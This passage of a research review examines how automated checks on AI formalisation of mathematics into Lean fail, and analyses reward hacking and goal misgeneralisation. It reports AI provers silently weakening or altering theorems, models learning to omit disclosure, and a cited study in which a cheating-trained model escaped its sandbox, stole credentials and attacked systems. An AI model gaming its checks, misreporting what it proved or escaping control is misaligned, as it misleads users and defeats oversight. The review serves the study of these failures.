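Two model judges scored the agent's version for faithfulness. GPT-5.2 gave it 6 out of 10 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it 10. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so the people disagreed more than the models did. The Lean code looks correct to a reader who doesn't know Mathlib's convention for inverses. The determinant condition, by contrast, is easy to see and has no counterpart in the text.

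Back-translation has trouble with the agent's version for the same reason. A model that reads `A⁻¹` as "the inverse of A" will produce an English sentence almost identical to the original. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, describe a similar case with a Java assertion that was supposed to check that a list contains the inserted element at the right position. One candidate was correct except that it crashed when the element was `null`. Its English description didn't mention `null`, so a clause-by-clause comparison with the original gave it a perfect score of 1.0. Running the code on generated inputs exposed the fault.

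Equivalence checking depends on a trusted formal statement, which in this case would include the condition that every matrix in G is invertible. The trusted statement follows immediately from the agent's version, but the reverse derivation fails because the agent's version is false. The determinant version is harder to catch. It follows immediately from the trusted statement, and a prover can prove the trusted statement without using the determinant version at all, by taking a matrix A in G and multiplying it by A⁻¹ to get the identity. A naive check would then declare the two statements equivalent. Some checkers therefore require each proof to use the statement it starts from.

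A prover can try to refute a formal statement without a trusted version to compare it with. By trying n = 1 and G = {0}, it can disprove the agent's statement in a few lines, but it can't disprove the determinant version, which is true. This seriously limits refutation as a way to detect formalisation gaming, which by definition produces statements that have proofs.

### How accurate semantic judges are

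Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and had eight systems translate them into Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded every translation that Lean accepted. A translation passed if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10.

The agent from the matrix example could search Mathlib and revise its code after reading Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of its 227 translations (87.2 per cent), but only 131 (57.7 per cent) also passed the judges. An expert read 70 of the translations that had passed both checks and confirmed 67 (95.7 per cent). Three reviewers read all 67 translations that Lean had accepted but the judges had rejected. The majority agreed with the judges on 54 (80.6 per cent) and considered the other 13 faithful.

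These audits give a rough estimate of both error rates. If about 4 per cent of the 131 accepted translations (about 6) were wrong, the judges caught 54 of roughly 60 unfaithful translations (91 per cent) and rejected 13 of roughly 138 faithful ones (9 per cent). The two kinds of error partly cancel, and the agent's true success rate was probably about 61 per cent.

A catch rate of 91 per cent is good enough for many purposes, but perhaps not for setting a reward. With these judges and no penalty, the easy substitute in the earlier payoff example would earn about 0.085 on average and the faithful translation about 0.045. However, the agent's errors weren't attempts to make theorems easier, and judges may find blatant substitutes easier to spot.

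In a second audit, Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on 59 translations by another system, Harmonic's prover Aristotle. The rule agreed with the majority view of three reviewers on 54 of them. LeanScorer, an existing method in which one language model scores parts of the statement separately, agreed with the reviewers on 45.

Lean later showed that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. In one, the translator had dropped the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement is false. A refutation check can catch this kind of mistake even when careful readers miss it.

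Requiring two judges to agree added little protection. Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the experiments, Gemini-2.5-Pro also accepted 1,309, or 98.7 per cent. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second judge is likely to miss many of the errors that the first missed. If two judges each missed 10 per cent of errors independently, only 1 per cent would get past both. The judges did disagree on some translations, including the matrix example, which GPT-5.2 rejected and Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted.

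### When the translator is better than the judge

The same judge can be reliable for one translator and unreliable for another. Suppose that a share e of a translator's compiled statements are unfaithful, that the judge misses a share m of those, and that it wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. The share of rejections that are correct is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

With m and f both at 10 per cent, 79 per cent of rejections are correct if the translator is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but only 8 per cent are correct if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The share drops because, although the judge's error rates are the same, there are fewer errors for it to find and more faithful statements for it to reject by mistake.

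This seems to have happened with recent models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote them in a single attempt without tools. GPT-5.2 accepted 83 per cent of each model's translations, compared with 21 per cent of its own single attempts. It rejected another 54 translations that Lean had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, which had access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 and found real translation errors in only 4.

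Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, so the review might have been too lenient. On older translations that people had labelled, the same procedure missed about one error in six. But some evidence against GPT-5.2 doesn't depend on the review. In nine cases GPT-5.2 gave different grades to the two models' translations of the same text, although Lean could prove the two formal statements equivalent. The study didn't audit the accepted translations, so it doesn't give either model's overall error rate. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them during training.

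A developer who used GPT-5.2 as the judge when training one of these newer models would mostly penalise correct translations that looked unusual. The model might then learn to write in the style GPT-5.2 accepts, without its translations becoming more faithful.

### Proofs as evidence about meaning

Checks that use a prover avoid some of a judge's mistakes because Lean verifies every positive result, but the prover often fails to find a proof. Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that the expert had confirmed and tested whether other accepted translations of the same texts were equivalent to them. They used BEq, which tries to prove each statement from the other and checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. It certified 113 of 183 pairs (62 per cent) and left the other 70 unresolved, though these may still be equivalent. In 67 of the certified pairs, the two translations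 were written differently, so a simple text comparison wouldn't have matched them.

The FaithformBench study, described earlier, used proofs and refutations to test whole translation systems on correct steps and deliberately altered ones. Three language models judged that 97.8 per cent of the altered steps were wrong, so when a translator's version of one could be proved, the translation was usually unfaithful. The test gives only a minimum rate of unfaithfulness. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could get a perfect score by writing 0 = 0 for every correct step and 0 = 1 for every wrong one, even though this would discard all the mathematics.

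Mohammad and Sheikh try to catch such changes by testing what follows from a statement. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model writes probes, which are sentences that should follow from the original text or should follow only from a particular distortion of it.
2. Another model translates the probes into Lean.
3. A prover gets 30 seconds to derive each probe from the formal statement.
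4. The method compares the results with the expected ones and flags the statement if too many differ.

In the matrix example, a useful probe would be "the set {0} contains the identity matrix". This follows from the agent's faulty statement but shouldn't follow from the original, so deriving it would reveal the fault.

"The set {1, −1} contains 1" should follow from the original theorem and isn't a special case of the determinant version. But it is obviously true, so the prover can prove it without using either. A strong enough prover could do the same for every consequence of a true theorem. The method can therefore detect a true but overly weak statement only when its prover is too weak to prove the probes directly. A better prover would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also make some weak statements look faithful. The probes also need faithful translations.

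The reported results are nevertheless strong. On statements with artificial errors, and with the false-alarm rate held at about 3 per cent, the methods caught these shares of the errors:

| Method | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Lean's check that the statement is well formed | 11% |
| Failure to find a proof | 41% |
| Back-translation | 59% |
| Semantic judge | 63% |
| Probes | 90% |

The probes were also close to human judgement on 384 translations by a real system. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the probes scored 0.77 against the experts' labels and a semantic judge scored 0.58. Two experts scored 0.81 against each other.

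The paper has careless errors that make its figures less trustworthy. It gives the benchmark's size as 2,183 pairs, but its breakdown adds up to 2,132, and the abstract attributes the 41 per cent figure to the wrong method. In the paper's pilot study, 19 per cent of one translator's formalisations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. The paper calls this translator state-of-the-art but doesn't name it, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

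### Testing examples and asking the author

Testing against known cases is especially useful for definitions, which no prover can refute because a definition isn't a claim. The faulty definition of an equidistributed sequence, which no sequence satisfied, would have failed as soon as someone tried a standard example. The tests have to include both objects that should satisfy the definition and objects that shouldn't. For a matrix group, for example, the set of 1 × 1 matrices 1 and −1 should qualify, and the zero matrix alone shouldn't.

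A finite set of examples can't prove that a definition is right, and somebody has to know the correct answer for each example. Liu and colleagues get those answers from the programmer. Their system keeps the most plausible candidates, searches for a concrete case on which two of them differ, and asks the programmer which outcome is intended. In the Java example, it would ask what should happen when the inserted element is `null`. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole system raised the share of returned formalisations that were correct from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one data set and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. In these tests, a program with access to the correct answers stood in for the programmer, so real programmers might do worse.

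The same approach would work well for mathematics. Whoever wrote the matrix statement knows what it was meant to say, which a judge does not, and could answer "Does the set containing only the zero matrix count?" without knowing any Lean.

### Separating the questions

Asking a judge for one overall grade combines several questions. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, separate them into four:

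- **Grounding.** Does every symbol stand for a concept in the text or a suitable library definition?
- **Statement.** Does each formal statement mean the same as the sentence it translates?
- **Coverage.** Does every claim in the text appear somewhere in the formal version?
- **Inference.** Does the conclusion follow from the stated premises and steps?

The difference between statement and coverage matters for partial translations. The formal version of the 1983 Olympiad problem discussed earlier states the right inequality but omits the question of when equality holds, so it could pass the statement check but fails on coverage. The matrix example fails on grounding, because Mathlib's inverse isn't the textbook's inverse. In experiments with a separate judge for each question, the statement judge filtered out the most errors of meaning.

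Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use a finer comparison to decide whether a Lean result should count as evidence. Their system looks for the first error in a written proof. It divides the proof into small claims, translates some of them into Lean, and scores each translation for faithfulness. The score is

√(premises × conclusion) × overall match,

with each part between 0 and 1. If the translation keeps three of four premises and is otherwise perfect, the score is √0.75, or about 0.87. A translation with a low score goes back for revision. If it still fails, the system ignores whatever Lean could prove about it.

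A score like this can miss conditions that the text leaves implicit. The matrix statement never explicitly mentions invertibility. If the model doesn't include it among the premises to be matched, the agent's translation could receive full marks.

The researchers tested the system on 350 proofs of Olympiad-style problems in which experts had marked the first error, if there was one. The table shows how often different versions of the system gave exactly the right answer:

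| Set-up | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the whole proof | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Model judges small steps, without formal evidence | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Formal evidence with a loose faithfulness test | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Formal evidence with a strict faithfulness test | 81.4% | 74.0% |

Formal evidence did not help the smaller model and made GPT-5.4 slightly worse when the test for faithfulness was loose. When the test was strict, the evidence helped both models, and GPT-5.4 gave the right answer on 37 more proofs than with the loose test. The test was a language model's judgement, so an imperfect judge can still be useful for deciding which formal results to discard. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from dividing the proofs into small steps rather than from Lean.

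### A limit on what any checker can do

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no AI system can always resolve one kind of ambiguity in mathematical text. Their example starts with a textbook that lists infinitely many polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Each polynomial p has a variable n and at least nine further variables x₁, x₂, …, x_k. For one of these polynomials, the text defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

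p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity is school algebra, but the definition assumes that N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, neither N nor r exists. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must then decline to translate the passage.

A careless translation of the passage can easily pass Lean's check. Take the simplified case p = x₁ + x₂ − n, which has only two variables besides n. The equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. As in the matrix example, a default value has filled a gap the author didn't know about.

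Research on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a way to decide whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, showed that for any computer program there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input, so telling whether N exists is at least as hard as telling whether a program has such an input.

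Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether another program halts on a given input. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even a device that could answer every such question could not be used to decide, in every case, whether a program halts on all inputs. One could ask the device about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if the program halts on every input, this search never ends.

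Logicians rank such problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. The halting problem is at the first level and the existence of N is at the second. Bastounis and colleagues construct a version of the passage for every higher level by adding alternations to the definition of N. A translator that always either translated faithfully or correctly declined would have to handle every version. No level of the hierarchy contains that combined problem, and this is what Bastounis and colleagues mean when they call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

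The theorem rules out a translator that is always right, whatever the text. It sets no minimum error rate on the texts that mathematicians actually write, in which an author normally proves that a smallest number exists before naming it. A translator could fail on some of these artificial passages and still be right about every theorem in an ordinary textbook. The theorem is therefore compatible with a checker that is 91 per cent, or even 99.9 per cent, accurate on textbook statements.

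It is also debatable whether a translator has to know if N exists. It could write the assumption into the formal statement: "there is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution, and the number r defined from it satisfies the identity". If no such n exists, this statement is false, which seems a fair rendering of a passage that rests on a false assumption. The prover would then have to find out whether the statement is true, just as a translator can write down Goldbach's conjecture faithfully and leave its truth open. The theorem still applies to translators that must decide whether a passage makes sense before they translate it. Writing assumptions into the statement works only if every such assumption is made explicit and none is replaced by a default value.

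### When the judge decides what survives

The accuracy figures so far describe judges that grade finished work, but a system can also keep trying until a judge accepts something. Suppose that a judge accepts 91 per cent of faithful translations and 9 per cent of unfaithful ones, and that the system makes independent attempts until one passes. If 60 per cent of its attempts are faithful, about 94 per cent of the accepted translations will be faithful. With the same judge, that figure falls to 53 per cent if only 10 per cent of attempts are faithful, and to 9 per cent if 1 per cent are. Retrying is therefore most likely to end in an unfaithful translation on the texts that are hardest to translate, even if the system learns nothing about the judge.

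Training adds a second problem, because it reinforces whichever errors the judge misses. Each kind of check misses different errors. Refutation can't catch trivially true statements. Back-translation can reward a model that repeats the original text. A semantic judge that doesn't account for Mathlib's default values would reward statements that depend on them. Combining the checks catches many of these errors, but training would still reinforce any that pass them all.

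Zhang and colleagues tested a check inside a revision loop by comparing GPT-5.2 with and without access to Lean's error messages, and with no other tools. The messages raised the number of translations that Lean accepted from 54 to 203, and the number that also passed the judges from 45 to 127. But the number that Lean accepted and the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. The agent was revising its code to get rid of Lean's errors, and in doing so it often changed the meaning.

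Long runs were less reliable. When the agent could see Lean's messages, the judges passed 83 per cent of the translations it finished in one or two steps, but only 12 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder texts take longer, which probably explains part of the difference. A developer could still use a long run as a signal that a person should read the result.

In that experiment the semantic judges graded only the final statement. Xu and colleagues put judges inside the revision loop and studied when a revision can damage a correct translation. They prove that a judge must first wrongly reject the correct translation, because otherwise the loop would have stopped there. Then either the revision must introduce an error that no judge checks for or that the relevant judges miss, or the loop must rank progress with the prover above the judges' rejections.

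They also give a bound on the harm from adding another check. Suppose a loop returns a correct translation for 60 per cent of problems and a wrong one for 10 per cent. If a new check rejects 9 per cent of the correct translations, the share of problems that get a wrong translation can rise by at most 0.6 × 9, or 5.4 percentage points, to 15.4 per cent. A check that never rejects a correct translation can't increase this share. The bound assumes that both versions of the loop see the same series of attempts, so it doesn't apply to a model that changes its behaviour in response to the new check.

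In the experiments, a loop that gave priority to the prover accepted changes of meaning that its own judges had already flagged. With Reflexion, a standard revision method, the prover accepted 96 per cent of the translations of miniF2F competition problems, but only 75 per cent were also judged faithful in a separate check. The same language model wrote the translations and did this check, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

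Selecting the best of several attempts is a milder form of pressure. Mohammad and Sheikh used their probe score to choose among a translator's outputs, and sometimes showed the translator a failed probe so that it could try again. The share of outputs with a changed meaning fell from 19.4 to 10.3 per cent with four candidates, and to 8.7 per cent with eight. The check clearly helped, but doubling the candidates removed few of the remaining errors.

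Meta's textbook project shows the risk of relying on such checks at scale. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the project tested its translations for faithfulness and cheating, but other AI models did most of the testing. Lean experts who read the published results soon found the fatal errors described earlier, which the project's judges had either missed or failed to stop.

There is less direct evidence on whether translators learn to exploit a judge during training. The FormaRL experiments found no clear sign of this, but their reward didn't require a proof, so the translator had less to gain from statements that were easy to prove. A better test would train a strong translator with a reward that requires both one judge's approval and a proof. Mathematicians would grade its translations at regular intervals without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge's acceptance rate kept rising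 while the mathematicians' didn't, the translator would be learning to satisfy the judge rather than to translate more faithfully.

The mathematicians should spend most of their time on translations that the judge accepted, since any successful exploit will be among them. The figure of 95.7 per cent comes from an agent whose developers had not trained it against the two judges, so it may not hold for a translator trained against them.

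## Specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or neither

A system that translates mathematics into a formal language may weaken a theorem because it learned in training to satisfy an imperfect judge, in which case the reward is at fault. It may also have learned the wrong goal from a sound reward, read a carelessly worded question literally, or made a mistake. These causes need different remedies. A better reward won't fix a question that left out a condition, and more training under a faulty reward can make the system worse.

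Krakovna and colleagues illustrate specification gaming with a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. They attribute the failure to the reward, since the learning algorithm worked correctly, and warn that a better algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. When a system writes its own formal statement, acceptance by the kernel is like the height of that face, in that it normally accompanies success but can also be achieved without it.

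### When a reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put this idea into mathematics. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward that training uses. A policy π is a rule for choosing what to do, and J(π) is the average reward it earns. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

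J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

For a formalisation task, let the proxy reward be 1 for any proof that the kernel accepts, and the true reward 1 only for a proof of a faithful statement. Suppose, as in the earlier payoff example, that a system proves 5 per cent of faithful statements and 90 per cent of easy substitutes. Compare a careful policy with one that substitutes an easier theorem in 40 per cent of attempts:

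| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always translates faithfully | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Substitutes in 40% of attempts | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward almost eightfold but cuts the true reward by 40%, so the rewards are hackable.

Adding a semantic judge doesn't change this unless the judge is perfect. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of substitutes and never rejects a faithful statement. A policy that always substitutes then earns a proxy reward of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and a true reward of 0. A policy that translates faithfully but gives up on one theorem in five earns 0.04 on both, so it ranks below the substituting policy on the proxy despite its higher true reward.

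But the policy that always translates faithfully still earns 0.05, more than either of these, so training that found the best policy would find the right one. A reward is hackable if some change of policy would be both rewarded and harmful, whether or not training would make that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative in this way. They prove that if a system may choose at random among its options, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, which makes almost every practical reward hackable.

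An incomplete reward can still be safe when the choices are more limited. In one of their examples, a robot can clean or not clean each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but is unhackable, because the robot can't raise it by making the house dirtier overall. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Omitting things is safe here if together they matter less than any single thing included. A reward for kernel acceptance fails this test badly, because it omits faithfulness, and a proof of the wrong theorem may be worth nothing. If people fix a faithful statement in advance and the checker works correctly, the system can't change the theorem, so rewarding acceptance is the same as rewarding a proof of the intended theorem.

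### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But on every training level, running to the right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, and the agent learned to run to the right.

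Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting and that its behaviour there look more like the pursuit of some other goal than like the output of a policy with no goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test of capability is whether a little tuning or a better prompt would get the system to do the task well. Without this condition, a system that can't do the task would count as having a wrong goal. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

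In one of their examples, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which it evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as though its task was to ask at least one question first.

Specification gaming differs from goal misgeneralisation mainly in that the training reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward didn't favour that behaviour, but the system competently does the wrong thing in a new setting.

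The boundary between specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation depends on how broadly one defines the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, and on that view always placing the coin at the end was a misspecification. A narrower definition counts only the scores given to the behaviour that occurred in training, and on that view nothing was wrong with the specification. The narrower definition is more useful here because it keeps the two terms apart. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the same system can still have both problems, since designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalise badly from it.

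### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to four ways in which a system might produce an unfaithful formal statement.

| Case | Did the reward favour the error? | Could the system have done the intended task? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward ignores the original text, and the system learns to write easy statements | Yes | Often | Specification gaming |
| A system trained only on fixed, correct statements weakens them once it may write its own | No | Yes | Goal misgeneralisation |
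| A system answers a question literally, and the question lacks a condition | Usually not | Only if it could infer the condition | Neither, or a failure to infer intent |
| A system swaps two quantifiers at random | No | Not reliably | Incompetence |

The experiments that removed one check during training are clear examples of specification gaming, partly because the models' behaviour matched the gap in the reward. In Huang and colleagues' FormaRL experiments, the model wrote irrelevant Lean statements when the judge was removed and copied English when the Lean check was removed. In program verification, Tan's model drifted towards templates that earned only the partial credit for compiling. Incompetence wouldn't explain why the errors followed the scoring rules so closely.

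Nobody has clearly demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in formalisation, but there are two candidates. The first comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested two provers on miniF2F's 244 test problems, before the adversarial training described earlier, and measured how often they changed the statements. In up to 32 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 altered the statement at least once for 17 problems (7 per cent) and Goedel-Prover-V2 for 59 (24 per cent). According to Wang and colleagues, Goedel-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning used a static set of statements. If altered statements were always rejected during that training, the model was never rewarded for altering one.

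Wang and colleagues don't report whether the earlier reward rejected altered statements. If it accepted any file that compiled, the alterations are specification gaming. Some may also have been improvements, since many of miniF2F's statements were wrong, and Wang and colleagues link the higher rate in Goedel-Prover-V2 to its stronger ability to correct itself. After their own training, which gave half the normal reward for proving an altered statement, the counts rose to 32 and 66. The half reward may explain that increase, but the earlier reward may not explain the original counts.

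A prover that weakens a theorem it can't prove, even an open problem, can still meet Shah and colleagues' condition that the system be capable of the intended behaviour. That behaviour includes leaving the statement alone and reporting failure, which requires no mathematical skill.

The other candidate is the silent repair of wrong proofs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* calls a translator "biased" if it overrides a changed number, symbol or step with its own inference, and suggests that the translator learned to do this in training. This resembles the coin example. If every proof in the training data is correct, "translate what the author wrote" and "write a correct proof" lead to the same output, and the outputs differ only when the author makes a mistake. But if the training data included wrong proofs and the reward depended on Lean's acceptance, the reward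 favoured the repairs, and this would be specification gaming.

The Erdős problems with missing conditions are harder to classify. Taking n = 1 in Problem 728 satisfies the literal question but misses its purpose, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming if the question counts as the specification. It fits the test about training rewards less well, because a reward for correct answers to well-stated problems doesn't favour trivial readings of defective ones. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the flipped block to the celebrated Move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo, and they know of no objective way to separate the good from the bad. The easy proof of Problem 124 is in between, since Erdős's wording permits it and nobody knows for certain what he meant.

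A randomly swapped quantifier is the easiest case to define but is hard to recognise from one example. If run again, the same system would probably make a different mistake or none, and some of its mistakes would make the theorem false. Incompetence can also produce consistent mistakes. A translator that hasn't learned Mathlib's convention for division will get it wrong every time, whether the error helps the proof or prevents it.

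### Bad habits without a bad reward

Two results from 2025 suggest that the question about the reward doesn't cover every cause. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. A program could pass that test only by special-casing its input, which they counted as a hack. They generated answers with a system prompt that encouraged passing the tests by any means, and 28 per cent of the answers were hacks. They then discarded every hack and trained the model on the remaining answers, without that system prompt.

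The trained model hacked more often than before on new tasks of the same kind. A model trained on its honest answers with the original prompt still in place hacked less. The increase probably occurred because the honest answers came with reasoning about the tests, which training reinforced along with the honest programs. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them.

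This is neither specification gaming, because every final answer in the training data was honest, nor goal misgeneralisation as usually understood, because the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. In formalisation, a developer could conceivably train only on faithful translations and still reinforce reasoning such as "this reading would make the theorem easy to prove". However, the study's data set had only 146 examples, and Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

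Anthropic found that gaming can also arise without a faulty reward. When its researchers continued a model's training on synthetic documents about reward hacking, the model's rate of reward hacking changed, mostly within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens (word fragments). A translator could therefore, in principle, learn to game from reading about it.

### Why the Lean file isn't enough

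Suppose a theorem is about all real numbers, but a Lean file proves it only for non-negative ones. The same file could have been produced in at least four ways. A model might have learned that such restrictions earn rewards. It might have learned to value finished proofs while training on statements that were already correct, and kept that goal when it had to write the statement itself. The author might have been thinking of lengths and forgotten to mention that they can't be negative, or the translator might have chosen the wrong type by mistake.

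The same error occurs in statements whose writers had no such reward. Ospanov and colleagues list proofs restricted to non-negative numbers among the faults in miniF2F, which people formalised by hand. They also found omitted parts and added assumptions, faults that auditors also found in theorems written by AI agents. Identifying the cause requires knowing how the system was trained, what its reward was, what it does on other attempts, and what the original author meant.

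### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most direct experiment changes the reward and keeps everything else the same. *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 benchmark of methods for preventing reward hacking, provides a template. It compares models trained in an environment that has a loophole to a baseline trained in a version without it. A method succeeds if the model hacks no more often than the baseline and performs at least as well. The second requirement matters for formalisation because a translator that returned nothing would never produce an unfaithful theorem.

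For formalisation, researchers could take one saved copy of a translator and train it in two ways. One run would reward any accepted proof of a statement that passes an ordinary judge. The other would use the same problems but reward an accepted proof only after mathematicians had confirmed that the statement was faithful. If unfaithful statements became more common only in the first run, the reward would be the cause. The copy should be saved before any exploitation begins. Huang and colleagues, who trained models to write program contracts, expected that a model that had learned to write empty contracts might need many updates before it wrote useful ones again.

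*LongCat-Flash-Prover* comes close to this design by accident, because the exploiting and repaired models shared their first 80 training steps and so began with the same ability. Far more of the exploiting model's proofs failed the full inspection, which is good evidence that the reward caused much of the cheating. But the paper gives no failure rate for the model at step 80, so it doesn't show whether the repair reduced the cheating or only stopped it from increasing.

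The test proposed earlier, which compares the direction of errors at different stages of training, needs a fairly large sample. Suppose mathematicians classify 100 unfaithful translations from each stage, and the share that weaken the theorem rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.068,

so a rise of 20 percentage points is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With only 20 errors from each stage, the same rise would be 1.3 standard errors and would prove little. If 30 per cent of translations are unfaithful, finding 100 errors takes about 330 translations per stage.

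A shift in direction could still come from ordinary learning. A translator might learn to include forgotten hypotheses sooner than it learns to include every part of a conclusion. The errors that make theorems false would then disappear first, and the remaining errors would mostly weaken the theorem. Comparing the shift under both rewards would test for this, because ordinary learning should produce a similar shift in each run.

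Goal misgeneralisation needs a different test, since the reward must be correct throughout training. Researchers could train a prover only on fixed, faithful statements, reject any altered theorem, and then ask it to translate problems itself. If it wrote more weakened theorems than before training, and could translate the same problems faithfully when told to ignore provability, the result would meet Shah and colleagues' conditions. The researchers could then add a small share of training tasks in which the prover writes the statement and a mathematician scores its faithfulness. If that removed the problem, as randomly placing the coins largely did in the video game, the diagnosis would be more convincing.

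Giving a model an explicit option to report failure helps show whether it changes theorems out of a persistent habit or because the prompt demands a proof. Kim and colleagues included this option, but their nudged prompt added the hint and removed the example of a model reporting failure, so either change could have caused the extra unfaithful translations. A better design would test all four combinations of hint and example, with everything else the same. If the substitutions disappeared whenever the prompt included the example, the demand for a proof would be the likely cause. If they continued, the model would probably have a more general tendency to produce accepted proofs, or it fails to detect that it has changed the theorem.

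To find out whether a model notices that its theorem differs from the intended one, researchers should ask it twice whether the theorem is faithful, once in the same conversation and once in a new one that contains only the original text and the Lean statement. A model that calls the statement faithful both times may not understand the difference. If it spots the mismatch in the new conversation, it has at least some of the knowledge it needed, so pure incompetence is a less likely explanation.

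However, recognising an error in someone else's work is easier than avoiding it, so the answer in a new conversation doesn't prove that the model knew what it was doing when it wrote the theorem. The answer in the original conversation isn't conclusive either, because a model trained to get work accepted may say yes for the same reason that it changed the theorem.

### Disclosure

Whether a system discloses that it has changed the theorem is a separate question from why it did so. Mathematicians often prove a special case when they can't prove a conjecture, and a paper with "a partial result" in its title doesn't mislead readers. An AI system can likewise return a proof for non-negative numbers with a note that the negative case remains open. The reward may still have pushed it towards the easier case, but the user knows which theorem has been proved. Conversely, a system that misreads a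 definition can mislead its user without any gaming, because it can't disclose an error it hasn't detected.

In Case 177, GPT-5 added an axiom, but its final answer of "uncertain" gave the user some protection against it. Someone who received only the Lean file would not have seen that answer, so the file should also include a disclosure next to the theorem.

Ordinary rewards can discourage disclosure. In the earlier payoff example, a faithful translation receives an average reward of 0.05, and an unlabelled substitute receives 0.09 if the judge catches 90 per cent of substitutes. If the system adds a note saying that the theorem is weaker than requested, a judge that reads the note will always reject the substitute, for a reward of zero. Training would therefore favour leaving out the note, even though it is the most useful thing the system could add.

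Developers could correct this by giving some credit for an honest report of failure or a clearly labelled weaker theorem. For a system that has failed to prove the faithful theorem, that credit has to exceed the 0.09 it would earn on average by submitting an unlabelled substitute. If the credit is 0.1, a system with a 5 per cent chance of proving the faithful theorem earns an average of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 by trying first and reporting honestly if it fails, compared with 0.1 for reporting failure immediately. If its chance is only 0.5 per cent, trying adds just 0.0045, so on the hardest problems a reward for honesty may produce a system that reports honestly but makes little effort to prove the theorem.

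### Whether learned cheating carries over

A system might also learn to game rewards on other tasks and do the same when formalising mathematics. Developers train general-purpose models on many kinds of task, so learning to exploit a loophole in a programming exercise could affect how a model translates a theorem.

The strongest recent evidence of such transfer comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat in training. In simulated security tests, it then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The same model without this training never made such attacks.

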